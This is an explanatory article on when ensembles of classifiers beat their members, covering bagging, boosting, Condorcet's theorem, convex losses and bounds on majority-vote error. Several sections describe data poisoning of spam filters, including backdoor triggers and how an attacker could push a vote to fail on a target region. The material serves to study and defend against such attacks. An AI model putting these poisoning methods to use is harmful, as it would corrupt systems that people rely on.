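# When an ensemble is more accurate than its average member, and how poisoned training data can reverse this

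## What does it mean for an ensemble to beat its members?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a predictor that combines the outputs of several models, called its members. Weather services routinely use ensembles, as do most winners of prediction competitions. The usual reason is accuracy. In the widely read survey *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, Dietterich writes that the field's main discovery is that ensembles are "often much more accurate than the individual classifiers that make them up". This does not always hold, and someone who can tamper with the models' training data can make it fail.

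Suppose an email provider wants to separate spam from ordinary mail. It collects messages that people have already marked as one or the other, and these labelled messages are its training data. A training method uses them to produce a classifier, which is a rule that assigns each new message one of a fixed set of classes, here "spam" or "not spam". The classifier's accuracy is the share of messages it gets right, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. To measure either, the provider needs test data, meaning labelled messages that were not used in training, because success on the training data is weak evidence of success on new messages. The textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) describes an extreme case, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. It makes no mistakes on the training data but usually makes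 some on new data.

Now suppose the provider trains three filters. It can combine them by majority vote, which outputs the class that most members predict, or by score averaging, in which each filter gives a probability that the message is spam and the ensemble averages these before deciding. The two rules can disagree. If the filters put the probability of spam at 45%, 45% and 95%, two of the three vote "not spam", but the average is about 62%, so score averaging sends the message to the spam folder.

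### How people build ensembles

Three identical filters would always agree, so their vote would be exactly as accurate as a single filter. Every method of building an ensemble therefore needs a way to make its members differ.

Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", trains each member on a different resample of the data. From a training set of N examples, Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, drew N at random with replacement, so that some examples appeared several times and about 37% not at all. He trained a decision tree (a classifier that sorts an input through a series of simple questions) on each resample and combined the trees' predictions by voting. Averaging the trees' class probabilities instead gave virtually the same error rates. Bagging depends on resampling changing the model substantially. When Breiman bagged a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training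 example, which resampling hardly alters, the error rates on all six data sets stayed the same to the last printed decimal.

A random forest adds a second source of variety. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) again trained each tree on a resample, but at each split in the tree he allowed a choice from only a small random group of the input variables, sometimes a single one. This makes the individual trees less accurate but also less alike, and the vote gains more from the added variety than it loses from the weaker trees.

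With neural networks the resampling is often unnecessary, because training starts from random weights and two runs on the same data produce different networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained each network on the whole training set and averaged the predicted probabilities. They recommended five networks as the default. Bagging made their results worse. A resample leaves out more than a third of the distinct examples, and large networks do better with more data.

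The members of all these ensembles can train independently and in parallel. Boosting instead trains its members in sequence, each focusing on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. AdaBoost, the best-known version, gives every training example a weight, raises the weights of misclassified examples after each round, and combines the members in a vote that gives more weight to the more accurate ones. Boosting starts from a weak learner, which is a training method whose models are reliably somewhat better than chance, such as 55% accurate on a task with two equally common classes.

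### Three claims that sound alike

"The ensemble beats its members" can mean that it is more accurate than its average member, more accurate than its best member, or more accurate as it gains members. Writers switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Average member accuracy is the mean of the members' separate accuracies. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) starts by interpreting this as the accuracy to expect from picking one member at random for each input and using its answer. An ensemble that beats its average member is therefore more accurate than this random choice. Breiman's random forests beat their average tree on all 19 data sets in his main comparison, where he estimated each tree's error on the examples missing from its resample and averaged over the trees. In recognising printed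 letters, the forest had an error rate of 3.5%, compared with 19.8% for the average tree.

Beating the best member is harder. Suppose the email provider tests its three filters on ten messages. Filter A misclassifies one of them, and filters B and C misclassify four each, in this pattern:

| Messages | Filters in error | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | right |
| 2, 3 | B | right |
| 4, 5 | B and C | wrong |
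| 6, 7 | C | right |
| 8, 9, 10 | none | right |

Filter A is 90% accurate and the other two are 60% accurate, so the average member accuracy is 70%. The vote gets eight messages out of ten right, ten points better than the average member. It is ten points worse than filter A because B and C outvote A on messages 4 and 5. If three filters with these accuracies made their errors independently, the majority would still be right only 79.2% of the time, so the overlap between B and C does not really explain why the vote is less accurate than A.

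The table contradicts a well-known statement. Dietterich, citing Hansen and Salamon, writes that an ensemble is more accurate than any of its members if and only if the members are accurate (better than random guessing) and diverse (making different errors). All three filters are better than guessing and no two of them err on the same set of messages, but filter A alone is more accurate than the vote, so the condition is not sufficient. It is not necessary either. Three filters that are each right on only 40% of messages produce a vote that is right on 60% if exactly two of them are right whenever any of them is.

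The claim that an ensemble beats its best member works better as a rule of thumb, at least when the members are about equally accurate, because the average member is then nearly as good as the best. Bagged trees often have similar accuracy. So do the classifiers in textbook examples, which is probably why people still confuse the average member with the best. Seldin likens a majority vote to a panel of doctors whose joint diagnosis is usually more reliable than that of the best doctor on it, but he illustrates this with an inequality about the average. The three classifiers in his example all have the same error rate, so the average and the best are the same there.

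Losing to the best member is also a less serious failure than it sounds, because nobody knows beforehand which member is best. The provider would have to test the members on labelled data, and could still choose a poor one that happened to do well. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If the line-up contains enough poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky. The average member is the fair comparison for someone who would otherwise pick a model blindly, but someone with plenty of trustworthy test data can reasonably ask the ensemble to beat the best member.

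Adding members to an ensemble usually reduces its error by less and less, as in Breiman's bagging experiments. On a simulated problem with three classes, a single tree trained on the full training set misclassified 29.1% of test cases. This is slightly different from the average member's error, because each tree in the ensemble is trained only on a resample. The error fell to 21.8% with ten bagged trees, 19.4% with 25 and 19.3% with 50, and stayed there with 100. Most of the gain came from the first ten trees. Breiman later proved that the error of a random forest settles at a limit as the number of trees increases.

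As an ensemble grows, its error rate can approach a limit without improving with each added member. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) trained a neural network to tell melanomas from benign growths in images of skin, and made an ensemble by running it repeatedly with different random parts switched off. Accuracy over the whole test set showed no clear trend as the ensemble grew. But it clearly rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on the rest.

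The reason lies in the wrong-vote share, W, which is the fraction of members that misclassify a given input. With two classes and an odd number of members, the vote is wrong exactly when W is above one half. Bax proved that when an odd number of voters is drawn at random from a fixed pool, extra voters help on inputs where W is below one half and hurt where it is above, until the outcome is certain. Whether more voters are better overall therefore depends on the mix of inputs. Bax showed that for any pool, a single voter is best for some mixes, while three, five, or nearly the whole pool is best for others. The same mechanism can make a vote less accurate than its average member.

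### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who in 1785 considered a jury choosing between two verdicts, one of them correct. Suppose that every juror is right with the same probability p, greater than 1/2, and that the votes are independent, so that learning that one juror is wrong gives no information about the others. Then a majority of three jurors is more likely to be right than a single juror. Each additional pair of jurors raises the probability that the majority is right, and this probability approaches certainty as the jury grows.

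If three independent classifiers each err 10% of the time, their majority vote errs only 2.8% of the time. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do. Each of the three possible pairs errs alone with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and all three err with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the total is 3 × 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.028. With five such classifiers, the majority errs about 0.9% of the time. With 21 independent classifiers, the majority errs only 2.6% of the time even if each classifier errs 30% of the time.

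Adding two jurors to an odd-sized jury can change the verdict only if the original jury split by a single vote and both new jurors side with the minority. Among juries that split this closely, the majority is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. In these close cases, the new jurors therefore correct a wrong verdict with probability (1 − p) × p² and overturn a right one with probability p × (1 − p)². The first probability exceeds the second by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above 1/2, so the extra pair makes the jury more accurate.

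When p is below 1/2, the difference is negative and larger juries are less accurate, so the best jury has one member. If each juror is right 40% of the time, the majority vote is right 35.2% of the time with three jurors and 31.7% with five, and a large enough jury is almost certain to be wrong. Dietterich warns that voting also increases the error of classifiers when they make uncorrelated errors more than half the time. Riddle gives the same warning in *Ensembles*, a set of lecture slides.

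Condorcet noticed a smaller limitation, as Mattei and Garreau recount, which is that the steady improvement requires an odd number of jurors. If a tie counts as a failure, two jurors who are each right 90% of the time reach the correct verdict only 81% of the time.

Classifiers fit Condorcet's premises poorly. Members trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same inputs, so their errors are rarely independent. Their probability of being right also varies from input to input, which a single p hides. For example, a training method may produce filters that are 90% accurate overall but have a 99% chance of being right about an obvious advertisement and a 30% chance of being right about a cleverly written one. Even if the filters' errors on any given message are independent, enlarging the ensemble then makes the vote more reliable on the obvious advertisement and less reliable on the clever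 one. An attacker who wants the vote to fail on certain inputs can push the members' accuracy below one half on those inputs only and leave overall accuracy alone.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means adding, changing or removing training examples to alter what the trained model does. The email provider is easy to attack this way because its labels come from users who press a "report spam" button, and a spammer with a few thousand accounts can use the button to submit false labels.

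Untargeted poisoning is meant to lower accuracy overall. The spammer might report ordinary mail as spam and spam as ordinary mail until the filter is useless and the provider switches it off. Targeted poisoning is meant to cause errors only on particular inputs, such as the spammer's own newsletter, while the filter works normally on everything else. This is much harder to notice because accuracy on the provider's test data barely changes.

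In a backdoor attack, the poisoner ties the error to a trigger, a pattern they can add to any input later. The spammer plants training messages that are plainly spam, contain an odd phrase in the last line and are labeled "not spam". If the attack works, the filter lets through spam that contains the phrase and otherwise behaves normally. The target region is the set of inputs on which a poisoner wants errors. In a targeted attack it may be a single newsletter, and in a backdoor attack it is every spam message that carries the trigger.

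All of these examples use false labels, which a careful human checker could catch. "Clean-label" poisoning avoids this problem by using correct labels. The spammer could send many harmless messages that contain the odd phrase, and these would be correctly labelled "not spam". The filter may still come to treat the phrase as a sign of harmless mail. Clean-label poisoning can be used for an untargeted attack, a targeted one or a backdoor.

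How dangerous poisoning is depends on what the attacker knows and controls. The standard reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the OECD's summary, it classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. In the usual poisoning scenario, the attacker controls only a limited part of the training data, and not the training code, the voting rule or the test data. A backdoor attacker also needs some way to put the trigger into later inputs. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more, from knowing the full training set, the training method and the number of members to knowing only what sort of data the victim collects. With an ensemble, it also matters whether the attacker knows which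 examples reach which member. If a bagged ensemble's random draws are secret, the attacker can change the probability that a given member is poisoned but cannot choose which member is poisoned.

Evasion is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker alters the input after training and leaves the model unchanged. The best-known altered inputs are adversarial examples, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe as inputs that are close to the original training examples but that the network misclassifies, such as an image that looks unchanged to a person. One quick method shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the network's error. A backdoor trigger is also part of the input, but it works only because the model was trained on poisoned data.

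An ensemble can still beat its average member after a successful poisoning attack. Suppose three independent spam filters are each 90% accurate, so their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If poison lowers each filter to 80%, the vote drops to 89.6%, which is worse than before the attack but still well above the average member. If a backdoor instead makes all three filters pass every spam message with the trigger, the vote passes those messages too, and on them it is exactly as bad as its members. A vote can also fall below its best member without an attack, as filter A showed on clean data. Poison reverses the usual assumption about ensembles only when the vote becomes less accurate than the average of the same poisoned members.

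## On which measures of error is averaging guaranteed to help?

On some measures of error, such as squared error, an ensemble that averages its members' outputs can never do worse than its average member, no matter who trained the members or on what data, including poisoned data. This guarantee does not hold for accuracy, so poisoned training data can make an ensemble less accurate than its average member.

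### Convex losses

A loss measures how bad a prediction is, given the true answer. For a numerical prediction, such as tomorrow's temperature, a common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the truth. A loss is convex if, on a graph of loss against prediction, a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Squared error is convex because its graph is shaped like a bowl.

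Halfway along such a line, the height of the line is the average of the two losses, and the height of the graph is the loss of the averaged prediction. Convexity therefore means that averaging two predictions gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses. The same holds at every other point on the line, which takes care of unequal weights and so of larger ensembles. To average three predictions, average two of them and then mix the result with the third in the ratio two to one. The general result is Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss L and predictions ŷ₁ to ŷₖ,

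L((ŷ₁ + … + ŷₖ) / k) ≤ (L(ŷ₁) + … + L(ŷₖ)) / k.

The left side is the ensemble's loss and the right side is the members' average loss. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the ensemble also never does worse than its worst member, as Mattei and Garreau point out. The inequality does not guarantee that the ensemble does as well as its best member.

Unlike Condorcet's theorem, Jensen's inequality doesn't require members to be independent or right more often than not. It holds for every input, and so for the average over any test set, even if the members are copies of each other or all wrong in the same direction. But the ensemble may be no more accurate than its average member. For example, absolute error (the distance from the truth) is convex, but if all members guess too high, the ensemble's absolute error equals the average of their absolute errors.

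### Squared error and the members' spread

*Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) shows that, for squared error, the ensemble's error equals the members' average error minus their spread, which is the average squared distance of the members' predictions from the ensemble's. Suppose the truth is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 14, so the ensemble predicts 11. The members' average squared error is 7 and their spread is 6, so the ensemble's squared error is 1.

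| | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Member 2 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| Average | 11 | 7 | 6 |

The ensemble misses by 1, so its squared error is 1, which is 7 minus 6. This is far below the average member's squared error and equal to member 2's.

The proof starts by writing each member's error as the ensemble's error plus the member's deviation from the ensemble. Squaring this sum gives the ensemble's squared error, the squared deviation, and twice the product of the ensemble's error and the deviation. The deviations average to zero across the members, so the product term does too. The members' average squared error therefore equals the ensemble's squared error plus the spread, which is the average squared deviation. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013)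 sets out the same steps for weighted averages. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, and both the average error and the spread must use them.

Identical members have no spread, so averaging them gains nothing. But more spread does not always mean a better ensemble, because members can also disagree more by getting worse. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) used a related formula for probabilities to compare bagged ensembles of small and larger neural networks at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because they were better individually.

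Krogh and Vedelsby also noticed that the spread can be measured without knowing the truth. Since the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, the members' average error must be at least as large as their spread, so members that disagree strongly must have a large average error. They used this to choose which examples to label. They trained five networks on a simple step-shaped function, and each new training example was the one, out of 800 random candidates, on which the networks disagreed most. The ensemble learned clearly faster than with randomly chosen examples. Agreement does not show that the members are accurate, because if poison corrupts them all alike, they can agree perfectly on a wrong answer.

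Wood and colleagues complain that the Krogh and Vedelsby result is "often erroneously cited as the reason why all ensembles work". The result applies to squared error and to averaging, and it can fail under another combining rule, such as the median. Suppose the truth is 10, two members predict 4 and the third predicts 10. The members' average squared error is 24. Their mean prediction is 6, with a squared error of 16, but their median is 4, with a squared error of 36. The median fails here much as a majority vote would, because two of the three members make the same mistake.

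### Probabilities

Classifiers that output probabilities have convex losses too. The most common is cross-entropy, also called log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. The loss is 0 when that probability is 100%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 2.30 when it is 10%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The three spam filters put the probability of spam at 45%, 45% and 95%, which averages to about 62%. If the message is spam, the filters' average cross-entropy is 0.55 and the ensemble's is 0.48. If it is not spam, the figures are 1.40 and 0.96. Averaging helps in both cases, but how much it helps depends on the correct label, as Wood and colleagues proved for cross-entropy in general.

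The Brier score, another convex loss, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest). The gain from averaging again equals the members' spread, as *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) notes. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasting, uses the same argument and adds that this gain should grow on unfamiliar inputs if the members disagree more there.

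An alternative to the ordinary average of probabilities is the geometric average, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the nth root for n members, and rescales the results to sum to one. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a family of rules that runs from taking the lowest probability any member gives each class to taking the highest. They proved that the geometric average, the ordinary average and all the rules between them never have a higher cross-entropy than the average member, and that every rule outside this range sometimes does.

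Pessimistic rules for combining predictions fail when members disagree strongly. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the true one 50% and 10%. Taking the lowest probability for each class and rescaling gives the true class 17%, which is a cross-entropy of 1.79, compared with 1.50 for the average member. Optimistic rules fail when members agree on the true class's probability. Suppose there are three classes and both members give the true one 40%, but one member gives the remaining classes 50% and 10% while the other gives them 10% and 50%. Taking the highest probability for each class and rescaling lowers the true class from 40% to 29%.

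The choice of members can affect the accuracy of an ensemble of language models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested how best to divide five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. They scored the forecasts with a rescaled log loss that gives 0 points for always forecasting 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. The best of the 101 permitted combinations drew two forecasts from a fine-tuned open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, more than excluding any other model, although Grok 4 came only third on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. The differences are small, and the researchers chose the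 best combination on the same questions they scored it on, so the ranking is more believable than the exact figures.

### Why poison cannot reverse the inequality

Jensen's inequality holds however the members arrived at their predictions, so it also holds when some are poisoned. Suppose poison changes the third member's prediction in the earlier example from 14 to 44. The ensemble now predicts 21, and its squared error rises from 1 to 121, far more than that of either of the other two members. But the members' average squared error rises from 7 to 387, so the ensemble still beats its average member, and by a much wider margin than before.

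If the poison instead makes all three members predict 20, the ensemble also predicts 20. The spread is zero, so the ensemble and its average member both have a squared error of 100. With squared error or cross-entropy, poison can increase the error of both the members and the ensemble and remove the ensemble's advantage, but it cannot make the ensemble's error larger than its average member's.

That is little help to the ensemble's owner, who cares more about the jump from 1 to 121. But it does mean that an ensemble can do worse than its average member only if the loss is not convex or the inequality does not cover the combining rule.

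### Why accuracy is different

Classification error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average over a test set is the error rate. For a message that is not spam, the graph of this error is a step, at 0 when the predicted probability of spam is below 50% and at 1 when it is above. A straight line from a point on the graph just before the step to a point well beyond it passes below the upper part of the graph, so classification error is not convex.

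Averaging increases the classification error of the three spam filters if the message is not spam. The two filters at 45% are then right and the one at 95% is wrong, so their average error is one third. The averaged probability of 62% is on the wrong side of the step, so the ensemble's error is 1. On the same message, averaging lowered the cross-entropy from 1.40 to 0.96, so the ensemble's probability is better than the average member's by that measure, even though it leads to the wrong decision.

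A majority vote has the same problem. With two classes, it averages votes of 0 and 1 and then rounds. On an input where a share W of the members vote wrongly, the average member's error is W. Without rounding, the ensemble would report the share of votes as a probability, and its squared error would be W², which is never more than W. Rounding changes the error to 0 when W is below one half and to 1 when W is above it. With three members, the vote is still right if one member is wrong, but it is always wrong if two are, when a random member would be wrong only two times in three. The vote's error rate can never exceed twice that of its average member.

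Wood and colleagues proved that for classification error, the difference between the ensemble's error and the average error of its members depends on the true labels, whatever the combining rule. Knowing how the members disagree is therefore not enough to tell whether combining them helped, because the same disagreement can help on one input and hurt on another.

An attacker may need to poison only one member to exploit this. Suppose there are two classes, and four of five members give the true class a probability of 90%, while the poisoned fifth gives it one in a million. Ordinary averaging gives the true class 72%, but geometric averaging gives it only 27%, so the geometric ensemble is wrong although four of its five members are right. Its cross-entropy is 1.32, still well below the members' average of 2.85.

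In practice the gap between the two kinds of measure is usually milder. Mattei (2026) writes in the lecture slides *Ensembles in machine learning* that ensembles of neural networks do extremely well on measures like cross-entropy but are "a bit less impressive in terms of accuracy". An improvement in loss may also fail to carry over to measures other than accuracy. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn by minimising a squared error. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) averaged several of these models at each step. The squared error fell slightly, as the theory predicts, but standard measures of image quality did not consistently improve.

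### Adding members

Jensen's inequality compares an ensemble with a single member. Mattei and Garreau asked whether an ensemble also improves with each added member, and found that this too depends on convexity.

Their argument starts from the fact that the average of three predictions equals the average of their three pairwise averages. In the earlier example, the pairs predict 9.5, 11 and 12.5. Their squared errors are 0.25, 1 and 6.25, which average 2.5, while the full ensemble's squared error is 1. By Jensen's inequality, if the loss is convex, removing a member at random cannot help on average. Removing a particular member can still help, and in this example dropping the one that predicted 14 would cut the error to 0.25.

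To apply this to growing ensembles, Mattei and Garreau assume that the members are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights are exchangeable, even if they all learned from the same poisoned data. Boosted members are not, because each depends on the ones before it. For exchangeable members and a convex loss, the expected loss never rises as members join. Without exchangeability, adding a member can raise the expected loss. For example, if two independent members are right on average and each has an expected squared error of 1, their average has an expected squared error of 0.5, but adding a copy of the first member raises it to 0.56.

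Classification error behaves differently from cross-entropy. In an experiment that used 1,548 small skin images from the DermaMNIST dataset for training and 443 for testing, cross-entropy fell steadily as the ensemble grew, but accuracy had no clear trend. Cross-entropy fell even on the images where accuracy was getting worse.

Averaging can lower cross-entropy and accuracy at the same time, as an invented example shows. Suppose that on some image, half of all possible members give the true class 60% and the other half give it 10%. A single member is right half the time and has an average cross-entropy of 1.41. A very large ensemble gives the true class 35%. Its cross-entropy is lower, at 1.05, because averaging removes the 10% predictions, which had the largest errors. But averaging also removes the 60% predictions, which were correct, so the ensemble is always wrong on this image.

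In a second experiment, which involved no machine learning, Mattei and Garreau took several hundred people's guesses of the audience scores, out of 100, that upcoming films would receive, and averaged random groups of up to 50 guesses. For the three films they discuss, squared error fell as the groups grew. They then tried two losses that are convex for small misses but level off for large ones, so they penalize a huge miss little more than a big one. Under these losses, larger groups did better for *Ghost in the Shell*, where the crowd's average was within ten points of the actual score, and worse for *John Wick 2* and *Beauty and the Beast*, where it was further off.

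They proved a similar split for classification error. Once the ensemble is large enough, each added member lowers the expected error on inputs that an unlimited ensemble would classify correctly and raises it on inputs that an unlimited ensemble would get wrong. The theorem requires the members to be independent draws from the same distribution, along with some technical conditions on their scores. With more than two classes, the result about rising error covers only inputs on which the true class gets the lowest average score. Plain votes between two classes fail one of the conditions because no single voter can be undecided, and this same restriction causes Condorcet's trouble with even-sized juries. If voters may abstain, the error again falls or rises steadily once the ensemble is large enough.

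The second half of the theorem is the one useful to a poisoner. If the poison makes an unlimited ensemble wrong on the target region, then under the theorem's conditions a defender who keeps adding members trained on the same data will eventually increase the error rate there, even as the cross-entropy continues to fall.

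## When can a majority vote be less accurate than its average member?

A majority vote can have up to twice the error rate of its average member. It does worse than the average member when too many of its wrong decisions are narrow, with barely more than half of the members wrong. The limit holds however the members were trained, so even in a poisoned ensemble, voting can at most double the average member's error rate.

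### The factor-of-two bound

The proof applies Markov's inequality, a fact about averages, to the wrong-vote share W. If households own one car on average, at most half of them can own two or more, because otherwise those households alone would push the average above one. In general, if a quantity is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches a positive level c is at most its average divided by c.

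The average of W over all inputs equals the average member's error rate. In a table with a row for each input, a column for each member and a cross wherever a member is wrong, W is the share of crosses in an input's row, and a member's error rate is the share in its column. Averaging over the rows or over the columns gives the share of crosses in the whole table. For the three spam filters and ten messages, nine of the 30 cells have crosses, so both averages are 30%.

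The vote can be wrong only on inputs where W is at least one half. If fewer than half of the members are wrong, more than half choose the right class, and no other class can get as many votes. Markov's inequality with c = 1/2 then gives

vote's error rate ≤ share of inputs with W ≥ 1/2 ≤ 2 × average member's error rate.

*How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) traces this bound to a 1998 paper by David McAllester. The bound holds for any number of classes and any rule for breaking ties. Seldin also proves it for weighted votes, provided W and the average error rate use the same weights as the vote.

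If the members' average accuracy is a, the vote's accuracy is at least 2a − 1. A vote among members that are 95% accurate on average is therefore at least 90% accurate, and at an average of 80% the minimum is 60%. At 50% the bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing. Voting can lower accuracy by at most the members' average error rate, in percentage points, so the risk is larger with mediocre members than with very accurate ones.

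The proof relies only on counting errors, so, like Jensen's inequality, it still holds when the training data is poisoned. But the resulting limit on the vote's error rate depends on the error rates of the poisoned members, not on the ensemble's accuracy before the attack. If poisoning raises the average member's error rate from 5% to 30%, the limit, which is twice that average, rises from 10% to 60%.

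The bound also holds separately on any group of inputs, but it can be low overall and still be too high to be useful on the inputs that matter. If spam filters misclassify 2% of all mail on average, their vote misclassifies at most 4%. But if they misclassify an average of 60% of one spammer's newsletters, the bound exceeds 100%, and the vote may let every one of them through.

### How close a vote can come to the bound

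Bax showed that if an odd number m of members have an average error rate p below one half, the vote's error rate can be as high as 2mp/(m + 1), but no higher.

The proof counts how many wrong majority votes the members' errors can produce. Suppose three classifiers each misclassify 10 of 100 inputs, for 30 errors in total. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them err on the same input, so 30 errors can make at most 15 votes wrong. In general, m members make mp errors per input on average, and each wrong vote requires at least (m + 1)/2 errors. The vote's error rate is therefore at most mp divided by (m + 1)/2, which is Bax's formula.

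To reach the limit, no error can go to waste. A third error is wasted on an input that two members already get wrong, and so is a lone error on an input that the vote gets right. The three classifiers avoid both kinds of waste if each pair shares its own 5% of inputs:

| Share of inputs | A | B | C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5% | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
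| 5% | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 85% | right | right | right | right |

Each classifier errs on 10% of inputs, but the vote errs on 15% because the wrong votes are spread so that they often form a narrow majority, much as a political party can draw district boundaries so that its voters win many seats by narrow margins.

The members in this table are equally accurate, and their majority vote is less accurate than any of them. Choosing members of similar accuracy therefore does not ensure that the vote is at least as accurate as its average member.

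A majority vote can be less accurate than its average member only if the members' errors are correlated, but stronger correlation does not always make the vote worse. If the three classifiers erred on exactly the same 10% of inputs, the vote would also err on 10%. If they erred independently, the vote would err on 2.8%, and if no two erred on the same input, it would never err. The vote is least accurate between independence and full agreement, when errors overlap just enough to form a majority.

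Swapping right and wrong answers in the same construction gives the best case for poor members. The earlier example has this arrangement, with three filters that are each right on 40% of messages and a vote that is right on 60%. With two classes, Bax's formula applied to right answers shows that 60% is the highest accuracy a vote of three such filters can reach.

Among ensembles with an odd number of members, the vote's highest possible error rate rises with size, because a bare majority becomes a smaller share of the members. If the members' average error rate is 10%, the vote's error rate can reach 15% with three members, 16.7% with five and 19.8% with 101. With an even number of members it can reach 20%, because errors by half of them can be enough to make the vote wrong. Suppose an email provider has two filters, each of which wrongly marks a different 10% of messages as spam and makes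 no other errors. If the provider sends tied messages to the spam folder, the pair errs on 20% of messages.

*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives two other constructions that approach the factor of two. Both have two classes, and in both slightly less than half of the members are perfect.

In the cruder construction, some members are always right and the rest are always wrong. With 50 of the first kind and 51 of the second, the average member errs on 50.5% of inputs and the vote errs on all of them. By Bax's formula for votes by randomly drawn members, a vote among 99 of these 101 members, drawn at random for each input, would be wrong about 75% of the time. About half of the increase in error from the average member to the full vote therefore comes from adding the last two members.

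Requiring the average member to be better than a coin toss would rule out this ensemble, but not a more worrying one. Suppose that 50 of 101 members are perfect, while the other 51 are all wrong on the same 10% of inputs and right on the rest. Every member is at least 90% accurate, and the average member errs on about 5.05% of inputs, but the vote errs on 10%. Shrinking the region where the 51 members fail could bring them arbitrarily close to perfect, and the vote's error rate would still be about twice the average member's. The vote is exactly as accurate as its worst members here, but less accurate than every member in Bax's construction.

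Older theories of voting often assumed that the average margin is positive. The margin on an input is the share of votes for the right class minus the largest share for any other class. In this example the average margin is about 0.9, where the maximum is 1, so that assumption does not rule out the problem either. Theisen and colleagues call such ensembles pathological and say that they are rare in practice. That is reasonable for ordinary training, but an attacker would try to make a narrow majority of members wrong on the same inputs.

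A bound that takes account of overlapping errors can sometimes show that a particular ensemble is safe. W is at least one half exactly when W² is at least one quarter, so Markov's inequality also limits the vote's error rate to four times the average of W². As Seldin explains, that average is the probability that two members, drawn at random and possibly the same one twice, are both wrong on a random input. If this happens less than a quarter as often as a single random member is wrong, the vote must beat its average member. For example, if ten members each err on a separate 10% of inputs, two random draws are both wrong only 1% of the time. The vote's error rate is then at most 4%, well below the average member's 10%. (In fact it is zero.)

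### The competence condition

On a given input, a randomly chosen member errs with probability W. Compared with that member, the majority vote makes W fewer errors on average if it is right and 1 − W more if it is wrong. The vote is more accurate than its average member exactly when the total decrease in errors over all inputs exceeds the total increase.

The following invented ensemble has five members and two classes.

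| Members wrong | Share of inputs | Majority vote | Effect of voting on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | right | none |
| 1 | 10% | right | saves 0.2 errors |
| 2 | 8% | right | saves 0.4 errors |
| 3 | 5% | wrong | costs 0.4 errors |
| 4 | 4% | wrong | costs 0.2 errors |
| 5 | 3% | wrong | none |

Per 100 inputs, the vote avoids 5.2 of the average member's errors and adds 2.8, so its error rate is 12%, 2.4 points below the average member's 14.4%. Inputs with close votes affect this difference most. Inputs on which the members all agree don't affect it, even if the members are all wrong.

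Theisen and colleagues' competence condition requires that, for every t from 0 to 1/2,

P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t),

where P is the share of inputs that satisfy the expression in brackets. The left side covers inputs that the vote gets right by a margin no larger than some limit, and the right side covers ties and inputs on which most members are wrong by a margin no larger than the same limit. With t = 0.4, for example, the condition compares votes in which 40% to 50% of the members are wrong with votes in which 50% to 60% are. In other words, close votes must go the right way at least as often as the wrong way, however strictly or loosely one defines "close".

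Kim and colleagues describe competent ensembles informally as those in which, on average across the data, most members are more likely to be right than not. That description is too weak, because it fits the ensemble with 50 perfect members and 51 that share a blind spot, where most members are right on 90% of inputs. The competence condition excludes this ensemble because, with t = 0.4, its left side is zero, since the majority is never narrowly right, and its right side is 10%.

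The proof that competence rules out harm compares the errors that voting removes and adds on each input. If W is at least t but below one half, voting removes at least t errors. If W is between one half and 1 − t, voting adds at most 1 − W errors, which is at least t. Competence therefore means that, for every t, inputs where voting could add t or more errors are no more common than inputs where it removes t or more.

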